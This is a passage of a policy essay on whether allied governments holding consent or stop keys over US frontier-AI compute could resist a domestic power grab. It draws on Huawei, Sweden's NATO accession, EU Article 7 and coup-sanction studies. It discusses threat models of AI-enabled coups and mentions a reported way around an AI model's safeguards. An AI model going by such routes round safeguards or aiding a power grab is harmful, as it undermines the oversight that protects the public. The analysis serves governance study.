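In January 2020 Britain decided to let Huawei supply part of its 5G mobile network, despite months of American lobbying for a ban. The government excluded the company from the most sensitive parts of the network and capped its share of the rest at 35%. In July it reversed the decision. Operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and had to remove what they already had by the end of 2027. Ministers expected the change to cost up to £2 billion and to delay 5G by two to three years.

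Between those decisions, the United States had extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs. Because Huawei would have to find other chips, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded it could no longer vouch for the company's equipment. The United States had changed the facts that the British government relied on, so ministers could present the reversal as a response to new technical advice. The reversal also had causes besides American pressure, since 38 Conservative members of Parliament had already rebelled over Huawei in March, and relations with China were getting worse.

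A president could put similar pressure on a key holder without openly threatening it. If the American government controlled most of the information about a cluster, it could give allied experts new reasons to approve a job.

### The pipeline that Europe built anyway

In the early 1980s, French, West German, Italian and British companies had contracts to supply equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying the project. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to European companies that made equipment under American licences. The United States claimed control over these foreign-made goods because they were based on American technology, as it later did in its rule on ASML.

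The European governments told their companies to deliver. France ordered the French subsidiary of an American company, Dresser, to fulfil its contract, and Britain used a law against foreign interference in its trade. Even Margaret Thatcher, one of Reagan's closest allies, opposed him. The United States barred several of the companies from buying American oil and gas equipment or technology, but lifted the sanctions in November 1982. Reagan said the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet bloc, but France promptly denied being part of any such agreement.

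Western Europe relied heavily on American troops both in 1982, when it held firm, and forty years later, when the Netherlands gave way, so military dependence can't explain the difference. Europe had other advantages in 1982, when four large countries each had a company with a contract to protect and none had much to gain from a separate deal. They controlled the factories and could defeat the sanctions by carrying on with work they already wanted to do. The American position was also awkward because Reagan was still selling the Soviet Union grain. The Dutch had to negotiate mostly alone, over a company that could not build its best machines without American suppliers.

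### Two models withdrawn overnight

On the evening of 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 was good at finding flaws in software, and Fable 5 was a public model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says this was the first time export controls were enforced to restrict access to an AI model.

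The government's side said a trusted partner had found a serious way around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the flaw as narrow and says other public models could do the same things. The legal basis was also doubtful, because using a model over the internet may not count as an export. Even so, Rozenshtein explains that a letter of this kind can impose a licence requirement at once, without public consultation. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that no other agency had needed to review the letter.

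Allied users lost the models along with everyone else. Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, said British researchers had been studying the model, companies testing it and hospitals piloting it (Rennolds, 2026, *'Wake-up call'*). The British government spent the weekend asking for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told *The Telegraph* there was zero chance of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic offered it.

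On 26 June the US government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order four days later, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic was then still working with the government to restore Mythos to foreign partners.

Most allied leaders responded to Trump's crackdown on Anthropic by asking for access or promising to depend less on American AI. France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the civil service would use a tool based on models from the French company Mistral (Bergen and Nussbaum, *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was "never a good idea to have one option" (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). At their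 summit that week, the G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to American models (report carried by Euronext). None of these reported responses included a threat to withhold chips or chipmaking machines.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the order was probably not aimed at Europe, since Americans lost the models as well. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, agrees that allies were not the target but finds little comfort in this, because Leicht thinks Washington did not seriously consider the effect on them (Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*). For an ally deciding whether to refuse consent, the order's motive matters less than its speed. A president who wanted to punish that ally could send a similar letter, and companies that had since learned to check nationality could cut off its users while keeping Americans connected.

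American control has since become more routine. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now need official approval in practice, although the policy is nominally voluntary. The government has not published its rules, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) asks whether the rules prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute reportedly did not get to test Mythos 5.1, a later version, before its release (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*).

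### Could middle powers combine their chokepoints?

After the June order, the investor Judith Dada proposed in *The Economist* that middle powers bargain together. A Dutch threat to withhold lithography machines is weak alone but might be stronger when combined with South Korean memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment, and Canadian and Norwegian energy. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, supports the idea as a way to secure access to American models. A group would have more ways to respond if the United States retaliated, and would be using assets that already exist.

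Leicht considers a more ambitious coalition, which would build its own frontier AI for about $500 billion over four years. Leicht expects Washington to break it up by offering individual members data centres or exemptions from export controls, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. To make leaving harder, members could commit most of their money and infrastructure in advance, with no right to take it back. guywj accepts that the United States could draw members away from a bargaining coalition in the same way, but argues that its members would lose much less if it failed.

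There is already some sign that Britain is tempted to negotiate with Washington alone. Dada told the New Statesman (2026) that even committed opponents of Brexit were privately glad to be outside the European Union, because Britain could make its own deals with Washington on compute and model access.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also recommends that middle powers pool their strengths, but warns against using chokepoints to apply pressure, because that would invite a confrontation. It suggests sharing computing infrastructure and using government purchasing to support non-American suppliers. Public authorities in the European Union spend about €2 trillion a year, which makes them valuable customers. Even this milder plan could provoke Washington to restrict chips, tighten cloud contracts or use security ties to discourage members.

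The United States may already be discouraging separate groups. It leads Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains whose 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the European Union. According to Brookings, a draft State Department letter reported by Reuters in August 2026 says that countries can't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target seems to be a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a coalition of middle powers. It is not publicly known whether officials sent the letter.

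The pipeline dispute shows that allies can hold together against American pressure, which supports Dada's argument. But in 1982 each government was protecting a contract its own companies already had. A chokepoint coalition would ask the Dutch to risk ASML's business partly for Canada's benefit, while Washington offered the Dutch a better deal to leave. Leicht's worry about defection therefore seems justified, especially for a coalition that has to make threats and carry them out.

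### When silence is enough to refuse

A consent key would be easier for allies to use than a chokepoint threat. The Dutch government could block a job by withholding its signature when Washington asked for it, whereas using ASML against the United States would mean ordering a profitable company to stop deliveries.

Being able to refuse by doing nothing could matter more for a compute veto than it did in the Dutch and British cases. Both allies had that option and eventually acted as Washington wished, but the United States could get around a refusal by regulating ASML's machines itself and by cutting Huawei off from chips. If the hardware worked, Washington would have no such substitute for an allied signature. The key would then satisfy Dylan's first condition, and it might satisfy the second, since blocking one suspicious job would do the ally little direct harm. However, the key would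 not help the ally withstand retaliation.

Silence is also easier to defend than open defiance. Dylan notes that the American claim over Dutch machines helped the Dutch government with China, because it could say Washington had forced it to act. An allied minister could similarly tell a president that the technical review was unfinished or that parliament had not voted. Turkey's parliament blocked American troops in 2003 partly through abstentions. With a stop key, the minister would have no such excuse, because someone would have to send the order to halt.

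An ally could help just by delaying, even if it later gave in. Britain held to its original Huawei decision for almost six months, and the Dutch took eight months to restrict immersion lithography machines after the American controls of October 2022. If a power grab depended on a large new computing job and would succeed or fail within weeks, a six-month delay might be enough to stop it. But a president in a hurry would apply pressure much faster than the Biden administration did, and the June 2026 order took effect within hours.

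Allies would find it easier to refuse the United States if their veto covered only large new computing jobs, because they could block a suspicious job and leave everything else running. If they had to renew a general licence for an entire cluster, withholding renewal would also shut down ordinary services, and ministers would face anger from their own voters as well as from the US president.

Under MacAskill's six-of-nine rule, a president would need signatures from five of the eight allies to unlock the model weights. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join a coalition against American wishes. If all three signed straight away, the president would need only two of Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands and Germany. The president could offer these five countries data centres or model access, which any that refused would lose.

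## Would a veto held abroad resist a power grab at home?

An allied veto would be most likely to work against an open coup, as long as allies could block the usurper by doing nothing. It would be much weaker against an elected leader who gathers power gradually and wins some of the court cases. Allies have often tolerated a friendly country whose democracy failed, especially when they needed its military bases.

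### The argument from foreign independence

The argument for putting keys in foreign hands has four premises:

1. A leader who wants to seize power can dismiss, prosecute, buy or replace domestic key holders.
2. The leader has no such powers over foreign governments.
3. Foreign governments fear that a dictator in the leading state would dominate them too.
4. The median leader of a group of democracies is unlikely to want a dictatorship.

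MacAskill uses the last two premises in Forethought's plan for a joint project. He expects member countries to demand checks and balances because each fears losing its power to the others. If all four premises hold, allies should still refuse consent to a power grab even after domestic officials can no longer stop it.

Some domestic officials are harder to remove than others. After the 2020 election, President Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, to find enough votes to change the state's result. Raffensperger refused, and the president could not dismiss him because Georgia's voters had elected him. But a leader can gradually weaken even independent institutions. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades and became authoritarian by 2020. In such cases,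 the head of state fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists.

A president can also put some pressure on foreign officials. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor and several judges of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. American companies had to stop serving them, and some of the officials lost bank cards and online accounts. Seventy-nine countries, including Britain, Canada, France and Germany, had signed a statement supporting the court that February, but the sanctions went ahead. A Dutch official who refused to sign for an American cluster could face the same treatment. A president can also try to influence who governs abroad. In October 2025 Trump said that the United States would not be generous to Argentina if President Javier Milei's side lost the coming election.

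Allies have good reason to fear an American dictator. Davidson argues that as long as power in the United States is divided, American companies compete to sell AI abroad, and many Americans would not want to dominate countries such as Britain. A single ruler could order the companies to charge extortionate prices and ignore foreign interests.

But fear can also make an ally consent. If the Japanese government expects the coup to succeed, refusing would make an enemy of the person who will soon control the world's strongest AI. Consenting early might earn Japan better terms. Each ally would also prefer that the others take the risk of refusing.

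A bigger gap in the claim about the median leader is that it concerns what leaders want for themselves. A leader who doesn't want to be a dictator may still tolerate one abroad, and a key holder may even share the usurper's politics. In *The Backsliding Bloc?* (2024), Meyerrose and Nooruddin studied votes in the United Nations Human Rights Council from 2006 to 2023 and found that governments weakening their own democracies systematically opposed the more intrusive international institutions, especially those promoting human rights and democracy. Such a government might approve a US president's use of compute to avoid setting a precedent for outside interference.

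An ally's democracy can also fail. South Korea would hold one of the nine keys in MacAskill's plan. On 3 December 2024 its elected president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got inside and voted it down about two and a half hours later. If the plan had been in place and Yoon had succeeded, a leader who had just seized power would have held one of the keys.

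### Dictatorships inside NATO

In NATO's founding treaty of 1949, the members declared that they were determined to safeguard democracy, individual liberty and the rule of law. Portugal was one of the 12 founders, although António de Oliveira Salazar had ruled it as a dictator since 1932. The other founders, nearly all of them democracies, wanted to use bases in the Azores, Portuguese islands in the Atlantic. Portugal remained a member until army officers overthrew the dictatorship in 1974. American officials then considered pushing the country out of NATO because communists had joined the new government.

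A group of colonels seized power in Greece on 21 April 1967. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a human rights case against the new regime through the Council of Europe, an organisation that promotes democracy and human rights. Investigators found that the regime tortured prisoners. Greece left the Council in December 1969, just before the other members could vote to suspend it.

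Greece stayed in NATO, whose treaty has no procedure for suspending a member. The United States stopped delivering heavy weapons after the coup but resumed in 1970, and in 1972 it began basing destroyers near Athens. The regime collapsed in July 1974, after it backed a coup in Cyprus and Turkey invaded the island. The countries that had confronted the colonels were mostly small northern ones that needed little from Greece.

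Turkey's armed forces overthrew the government in 1960, forced another to resign in 1971 and seized power again in 1980. In their first radio broadcast in 1960, the officers promised to remain loyal to NATO, and the United States later installed Jupiter missiles in Turkey. After the 1980 coup, Turkey had no delegation in the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly for about three years and the European Community froze aid, while American military aid increased.

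These precedents are discouraging because the United States is far more valuable to its allies than Portugal, Greece or Turkey ever was. But opposing those regimes would have meant giving up bases or expelling a NATO member. An ally with a consent key could refuse to approve a computing job and still stay in NATO and keep trading with the United States.

### Article 7 against Poland and Hungary

The European Union has a procedure, Article 7 of its treaty, for members that break its democratic rules. The other member governments can first declare a clear risk of a serious breach. If they later agree unanimously that a serious and persistent breach exists, a qualified majority can suspend the country's voting rights. The accused country has no vote at any stage, as European Movement Ireland's *Article 7 and Hungary's voting rights in the EU* explains.

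The European Commission, the EU's executive, started the Article 7 procedure against Poland in December 2017 over the independence of its judges. The European Parliament started it against Hungary in September 2018 over the courts, corruption, media freedom and minority rights. Neither case reached the sanctions stage, according to *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary* (Genovese, 2026). Poland and Hungary had promised to protect each other, and one friendly vote was enough to prevent a unanimous finding.

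The other governments did not even use the milder powers they had. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026), a human rights group, notes that they held many hearings on Hungary but never sent it a formal recommendation. The threat may still have had some effect. People close to the Hungarian government told investigative journalists that Prime Minister Viktor Orbán had come to see the threat as genuine, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU commissioner says EC still shares concerns that triggered Article 7 procedure*.

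Voters eventually removed both governments. Donald Tusk's coalition took office in Poland in late 2023, and the Commission withdrew its case against Poland in May 2024. When ministers discussed this, only Hungary objected, calling the withdrawal purely political (Agence Europe). Orbán lost the election of April 2026 after 16 years in power, but the case against Hungary remains open.

Ending the EU's Article 7 proceedings against Hungary requires at least 480 of the European Parliament's 719 votes. The EPP Group says in *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* that the country no longer breaches the EU's values. Hungary's new prime minister, Péter Magyar, belongs to the EPP's political family. Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026) reports that Socialist members want more reforms first, and that the decision has become part of the bargaining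 over the Parliament's mid-term reshuffle. Party interests would probably also affect allied governments' judgments about an American president.

The voting rule matters most for the design of a key. The other EU governments had to agree unanimously to act against Hungary, so one friendly government could protect it. A stop key that needed every ally's agreement would have the same flaw, since one ally could block its use. If Hungary had needed unanimous approval each year to keep its vote, a single critic could have suspended that vote. A consent key works more like this, because a would-be dictator has to collect approvals from allies.

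### How often do governments punish a coup?

*The Punishment Phase* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2014) measures how often international organisations suspend members whose democracy declines. It found 2,395 cases of such backsliding between 1981 and 2007, counting each country once for every year in which it occurred. Suspension followed in under 1% of them. The paper's definition of backsliding covers human rights violations and political states of emergency as well as coups and rigged elections, so many of the cases were probably mild.

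But the severity of backsliding made little difference. A country that had lost two points on a 21-point democracy scale was only 0.4 percentage points more likely to face a suspension or the threat of one than a country that had gained two. Countries that organisations had already suspended and readmitted were 29 percentage points more likely to face one if they backslid again, but there were only two such countries.

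International organizations are usually less likely to suspend powerful countries. In Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count 101 suspensions between 1939 and 2022, almost 70% of them for backsliding. Countries with more economic power, more oil or an alliance with a regional power were less likely to be suspended. In a study of 1980 to 2010, the same researchers also found fewer suspensions where voting rules and a large membership gave more countries a chance to block them.

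Governments respond more strongly to open coups than to fraudulent elections. In *Are All Dictators Equal?*, von Soest and Wahman (2013) studied sanctions that the United States and the European Union imposed on authoritarian states between 1990 and 2010 to promote democracy or human rights. They report in an article for Good Authority that the overthrow of an elected leader raised the chance of sanctions in a given year by 50 percentage points, a larger effect than fraudulent elections had.

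Sanctions were less likely against countries that had more foreign investment or sided with the West. The published version of the study, von Soest and Wahman's *Not all dictators are equal*, found that political alignment mattered especially after less dramatic events such as disputed elections. A sanctioning government could also choose targets too weak to hurt it.

That 50-point effect probably overstates what allies would do after a coup in Washington. No country in the sample has anything like American wealth or military power, and the United States was one of the two powers imposing the sanctions. Allies would have to act without their usual leader, against a country that could do them great harm.

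### What allies said about American actions

Allied leaders have sometimes openly criticised events in the United States. On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Trump broke into the Capitol while Congress was confirming Joe Biden's election. Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, called the scenes "disgraceful", and NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said that the result must be respected. Allies kept cooperating with the American government. Congress finished the count that night, so allies never had to decide what to do if the count could not be completed.

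Allied governments said less about a dispute over presidential power in June 2025. Trump took control of California's National Guard and sent troops to Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids, although the state's governor objected. A federal judge ruled this unlawful, but an appeals court let the deployment continue. Most allied governments treated it as an American matter, though Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that police had hit an Australian reporter with a rubber bullet.

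Allies had more at stake in the tariffs that Trump imposed under an emergency law in 2025. A trade court ruled them unlawful in May, but they stayed in force during the appeals. Japan, South Korea and the European Union all agreed trade deals with Washington in July. The Supreme Court struck the tariffs down the following February, long after these governments had made concessions.

Allies resisted more strongly when the territory of one of them was at stake. In January 2026, Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland, a Danish territory. The eight issued a joint statement supporting Denmark, and the European Parliament suspended work on its trade deal with the United States. Trump withdrew the threat within days. The allies' response supports the premise that they will resist being dominated. It also suggests that a usurper could reduce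 their resistance by leaving their territory alone until the coup was complete.

### An open coup

Suppose a US president loses an election and refuses to leave office. One evening in January, troops occupy the Capitol and detain the leaders of Congress. An hour later, the Defense Department asks to run a million copies of a frontier model to "restore order". The Canadian official responsible for the key sees live footage of soldiers, contradictory statements from American generals and a request that lists the job's size, model and owner.

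The official may have only a few hours. As Davidson described it on AXRP, Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* argues that plotters succeed by convincing the whole military that they have already won. Soldiers want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side, so a minority can take over if nobody visibly resists. In South Korea, Yoon gave up about six hours after declaring martial law. The July 2016 coup attempt in Turkey began in the evening and had failed by morning.

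If every large job needs consent, Canada can block one by not replying. Under MacAskill's rule, the president would have to collect five allied signatures before morning. The allies' silence might also help inside the United States, because officers who learned the clusters were still locked would have reason to doubt that the president had won.

The allies would lose this advantage if the job could run on a licence that still had days left, or if they had already consented to military work. They would then have to act openly, as they would with a stop key.

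Allied ministers would have to order a halt on the night of the coup, and governments tend to be cautious at such moments. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, the American secretary of state, John Kerry, first said he hoped for stability and continuity, and the United States clearly backed the elected government only later that night. A halt could also stop AI systems that loyal American officers were using against the coup.

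Allies could save time by letting a duty officer halt the clusters as soon as troops closed Congress. But then one frightened or deceived officer could shut them down by mistake.

The veto might help deter a power grab even if the allies' response was uncertain. Davidson and colleagues suggest in their Forethought paper that leaders might consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity. A president who couldn't predict what five foreign governments would do might decide not to try.

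### Emergency powers that grow by steps

Davidson thinks mature democracies are fairly resistant to military coups but less resistant to "executive coups", in which an elected leader removes the checks on their own power. He guesses there is a 10% chance of some kind of AI-enabled coup in the United States, but calls that number "very made up".

Suppose a popular president declares an emergency after a cyberattack shuts down hospitals, and then widens it over 18 months.

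| Month | What the president does | What the courts do | What the allies must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Puts the military in charge of protecting government networks | Uphold the order | A large job to find flaws in government software |
| 5 | Orders AI systems to screen federal employees as security risks | Allow it, but give employees a right to appeal | A job that reads employees' messages |
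| 11 | Replaces thousands of officials with AI systems that follow presidential orders | Reverse some dismissals and allow the rest | More computing power for public services |
| 18 | Uses the same systems to investigate opposition groups before an election | Disagree, with the Supreme Court still to rule | Renewal of all current permissions |

The allies would have months to think about each request, but no obvious moment to refuse. In the first month, refusing could leave hospitals exposed to another attack. By the eighteenth month, the allies would have approved three earlier requests, and American officials could point to court rulings in their favour. Davidson points out that observers often don't agree that an executive coup has taken place until near the end of the process. The European Parliament opened its case against Hungary eight years after Orbán returned to power.

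If Canada held a consent key, it could still block a job by doing nothing, but this would no longer look like caution in a crisis. The US government would ask why Canada was holding up a request that American judges had allowed. A stop key would be even less useful, because a Canadian minister would have to shut down working public services in another democracy over a dispute that its courts were still hearing.

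Requiring allied consent for each job would at least let the allies approve the software repairs and refuse the screening of employees' messages without having to call the president a dictator. This would require rules agreed in advance, such as a ban on government AI that puts one person's orders above the law. Inspectors would also have to check what the systems did, because they couldn't tell a job's purpose from the chip alone.

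Many Americans would object, with some reason, that voters had elected the president and the courts had allowed the screening, yet a foreign government was blocking it. An ally that intervened early enough to prevent a gradual power grab would sometimes block a policy that was merely harsh or unwise.

### Fixed triggers and permissions that lapse

A treaty could spare allied ministers from making a public accusation by letting them attribute a shutdown to its terms. It could list events that end all permissions automatically, such as soldiers preventing Congress from meeting, a president staying on after the term ends, or the government disobeying a final Supreme Court ruling. It could also make every permission lapse on a fixed date unless the allies renewed it.

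The African Union provides some evidence that fixed triggers help. Its rules require it to suspend a member after an unconstitutional change of government. It suspended Mauritania on 4 August 2005, the day after a coup, and again on 9 August 2008, three days after another, according to a table in Hardt and Sasley (2018). The table shows no suspensions by the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which has no such rule.

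In July 2013 the African Union suspended Egypt, one of its largest funders, within days of a military coup. An official said the Union's rules required the suspension. Other organisations hesitated, and many Arab leaders congratulated the new president, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recount.

American law also cuts off most aid to a government after the military overthrows an elected leader. That rule should have applied to Egypt, but the Obama administration wanted to preserve its relationship with the Egyptian army, so it declined to decide whether a coup had taken place. The African Union has avoided applying its own rule too, for example after the Zimbabwean army forced out President Robert Mugabe in 2017. A trigger therefore requires less courage from a reluctant government only if someone else decides whether it applies. The allies could give that decision to a standing panel of judges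 from several countries, who would have to rule within a few hours.

Triggers would do little to stop a gradual power grab. The president in the 18-month example never closes Congress, overstays a term or disobeys the Supreme Court. A broader trigger, such as any national emergency, would be useless because the United States has had at least one in force since 1979. A trigger based on court rulings fails if the president has filled the courts with loyalists. Davidson suggests that AI systems could instead follow the ruling that Supreme Court judges would give if they acted in good faith. Allied judges could apply the same test, but they would be accusing the real court of bad faith.

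Permissions that lapse by default have a different weakness, because renewing them becomes routine. The European Union's economic sanctions on Russia, adopted in 2014, expire every six months unless all members agree to extend them. For more than ten years the members extended them every time, even though some disliked them. An ally that had renewed an American cluster's licence 20 times would be making a public accusation if it refused to renew it again.

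Governments also try to remove expiry dates that worry them. In December 2025 the European Union froze the Russian central bank's assets indefinitely, so that a single member could no longer release them by refusing to renew the freeze. An American government would have a similar reason to press its allies for permanent permission, and could do so years before anyone planned a coup.

Requiring evidence for each renewal would make it harder for the allies to renew permission without thinking. Washington would have to admit inspectors and deliver their report before each renewal, and without a report the permission would end. If a president kept the inspectors out, the allies could refuse to renew without proving that a coup was under way.

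The European Union used a similar method on Hungary when it withheld billions of euros until the government met conditions on the rule of law. Wahl's *Hungary* still describes rebuilding those standards as a condition for releasing the money in 2026. But the conditions did not keep politics out of the decisions. The Commission released about €10 billion in December 2023, saying Hungary had reformed its courts, but it did so the day before a summit at which EU leaders needed Orbán's cooperation on Ukraine.

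## Could one ally use its veto to extract concessions?

An ally with a veto can withhold consent to extract an unrelated concession, a tactic called hold-up. The more urgently the leading state needs a job to run, the more it will concede. Turkey and Hungary used their vetoes this way over Sweden's entry into NATO, and Hungary has done so repeatedly in the European Union. Some rules would reduce what an ally could gain from hold-up, but several of them would also help a president get around the allies' veto during a power grab.

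### What a signature is worth

Suppose an American company wants to train a harmless new model, and each week of delay costs the United States $1 billion. Canada holds the only veto and loses nothing by waiting. Without Canada's approval, the United States would need ten weeks to move the job to machines not subject to the veto. Immediate approval would save the United States $10 billion, so Canada can demand concessions worth up to that amount. If the two governments split the saving equally, Canada gets $5 billion, perhaps through a trade deal.

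An ally could demand more for its approval when delay is more expensive. If a war raised the cost of delay to $5 billion a week, Canada could demand up to $50 billion for the same approval.

If eight allies hold keys and all of them must sign, they still can't get more than $10 billion in total as long as the United States pays only after all of them have signed, because waiting would be cheaper. But each ally does best by holding out while the others settle. If the United States had already paid seven allies $1 billion each, the eighth could still ask for up to $10 billion.

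Under MacAskill's two-thirds rule, the United States needs the support of only five of the eight allies. If Canada asks for $2 billion in return for its support, American officials can go to Japan instead. Because the United States can do without any three allies, the price of an ally's support should fall close to zero. Four allies could raise the price by refusing together, though each would be tempted to make a separate deal.

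Allies have the most leverage when each has a stop key it can use alone. A stop key halts everything the cluster does, so using it for a week does more damage than delaying one new job by a week. The ally can also repeat the threat. An ally that can only refuse to sign off on a job loses its leverage over that job once it finishes, but the holder of a stop key could accept a payment in May and threaten another halt in June.

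In practice, the United States could retaliate if Canada demanded concessions. An ally too frightened to defy a president during a coup would probably also be too frightened to demand billions for a routine signature. But if every ally must sign, a single bolder government could still withhold its signature until it got what it wanted.

### Unanimity in experiments and in Antarctica

In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg had groups of three Oxford students divide £20. One student proposed a split, and the money shrank by 10% each time the group rejected a proposal. In theory, a responder should accept 30%, a third of the 90% that would remain after a rejection. The proposer can therefore keep 70% under majority rule, which requires one other vote, but only 40% under unanimity, which requires both.

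The students took longer to agree under unanimity, both because more of them had to say yes and because individual students were more likely to reject the same offer when they had a veto. *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) reports a later experiment in which proposals failed more often in larger groups under both rules.

But delay can be useful. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2020) studied committees dividing a sum that could change if they waited. Committees using unanimity did at least as well as those using majority rule, and much better when a mistaken early agreement was costly. Approving a coup would be a very serious mistake, so the case for a demanding rule is stronger for compute than for dividing a £20 prize.

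Any voting country can block a decision at Antarctic Treaty meetings, so the meetings offer evidence of how governments behave when each holds a veto. In *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, Van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026) compared 366 working papers submitted since 1991. The meetings immediately adopted 80% of proposals to revise existing arrangements but only 38% of proposals for new ones. They usually deferred the remaining new proposals, or agreed to them without adopting a formal measure, rather than rejecting them. New proposals may have fared worse because they asked for more. Still, the pattern suggests that allies would readily renew familiar permissions but stall on new kinds of work, including the largest training runs.

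### Sweden's 22 months

Sweden and Finland applied to join NATO in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. All 30 NATO members had to ratify their entry, and by early October all but Turkey and Hungary had done so.

Turkey objected that Sweden, and to a lesser extent Finland, sheltered people it considered terrorists, including supporters of the PKK, a Kurdish militant group, and of the Gülen movement, which Turkey blames for the 2016 coup attempt. According to Lawfare, Turkey's central demand was the extradition of wanted individuals. In June 2022 the three countries signed a vague memorandum, and Turkey let the NATO applications go forward but did not yet ratify them. Finland joined on 4 April 2023, but Turkey kept Sweden waiting.

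By July 2023 Sweden had amended its constitution, changed its laws, expanded its cooperation against the PKK and resumed arms exports to Turkey, according to a NATO release that Airforce Technology describes. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan then also demanded that the European Union revive Turkey's stalled membership talks. Wilson Center's *Türkiye Moves to Unblock Sweden's NATO Membership* reports that Sweden promised to support those talks, along with a better customs deal and easier visas for Turks. Erdoğan agreed to send the ratification to parliament, but then linked ratification to American approval of F-16 fighter jet sales (SBS's *'A historic day'*).

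Turkey's parliament approved Sweden's NATO membership on 23 January 2024, 20 months after Sweden applied. Within days the US government approved the sale of F-16s and upgrade kits to Turkey for about $23 billion, and the sale of F-35s to Greece. Bildt, in *US approves F-16s for Turkey, moving Sweden NATO membership closer*, called this "a major package". Turkey had to pay for the jets, so the concession was permission to buy them.

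Hungary's demands were vaguer. It said it supported Swedish membership in principle but kept postponing the vote while asking Sweden to stop "vilifying" its government (ANSA (2024)). After Turkey ratified, Hungary was the only member that had not. Sweden's prime minister visited Budapest on 23 February, and Hungary agreed to buy four more Swedish Gripen fighters. Hungary's parliament approved Sweden's membership three days later, and Sweden joined NATO on 7 March.

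Turkey's demand that Sweden act against the PKK was at least relevant to whether Sweden should join NATO, so not all of this was hold-up. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reports that Turkish analysts, including Erdoğan's opponents, saw PKK fundraising and recruitment in Sweden as the main issue and thought the delay had made Sweden act. Turkey's demands about F-16s and its own EU membership had nothing to do with Sweden's fitness for NATO, and they came after Sweden had made concessions.

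Turkey's case also weakens the idea that fear of Washington would stop an ally from using its veto this way, since some of the concessions Turkey obtained came from the United States. A similar delay would be far more damaging in AI. If recent growth continued, the record for computing power at one site would increase about sevenfold during a 20-month dispute.

### Hungary's vetoes in the European Union

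The European Union needs unanimity for most foreign policy decisions, for admitting new members and for some budget decisions. The political scientist Michal Ovádek has counted 48 vetoes by member governments, of which Hungary cast 21 and Poland seven, according to Euronews (2026). Those numbers leave out threats that worked, which makes side payments very hard to count. Ovádek (2025) writes that threats have forced the EU to accommodate Hungary's demands or compensate the country, for instance by releasing money the EU had withheld over the rule of law.

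A dispute over an EU loan to Ukraine shows how urgency helps a veto holder. In December 2025 EU leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion. Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic promised not to block the loan as long as they didn't have to take part. IEP Bocconi's *The European Council That Quietly Ended the Era of the National Veto* interpreted their restraint as a sign that obstruction had become too costly. But one legal step still needed every government's agreement. In late January a damaged pipeline in Ukraine stopped carrying Russian oil to Hungary, and in February Hungary said it would block the loan until the oil flowed again.

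Ukraine risked running out of money as early as June, according to OSW's *Oil for a loan* (2026). Ukraine resumed the oil deliveries on 22 April, and EU ambassadors approved the loan the same day. OSW considers the resumed deliveries the direct reason Hungary changed its position. Slovakia's prime minister had also offered to "take over the baton" if Hungary dropped its veto (Kyiv Post's *Why Orbán’s Defeat Won’t (Yet) Unblock EU’s €90 billion Ukraine Loan*), so satisfying Hungary alone might not have been enough.

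Other members had worked around Hungary's veto for years. In December 2023 Orbán left the room while the other 26 leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine. According to the Finnish institute FIIA, they also issued statements as a group of 26, and some governments worked outside the EU in a "coalition of the willing". Ovádek adds that the EU has increasingly treated defence purchases as an internal market matter, where a qualified majority is enough.

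If a chip needs a fixed number of signatures, governments could not improvise a way around an obstructive ally. Any workaround would have to be in the rules from the start, and a president seizing power could use it too.

### After Orbán

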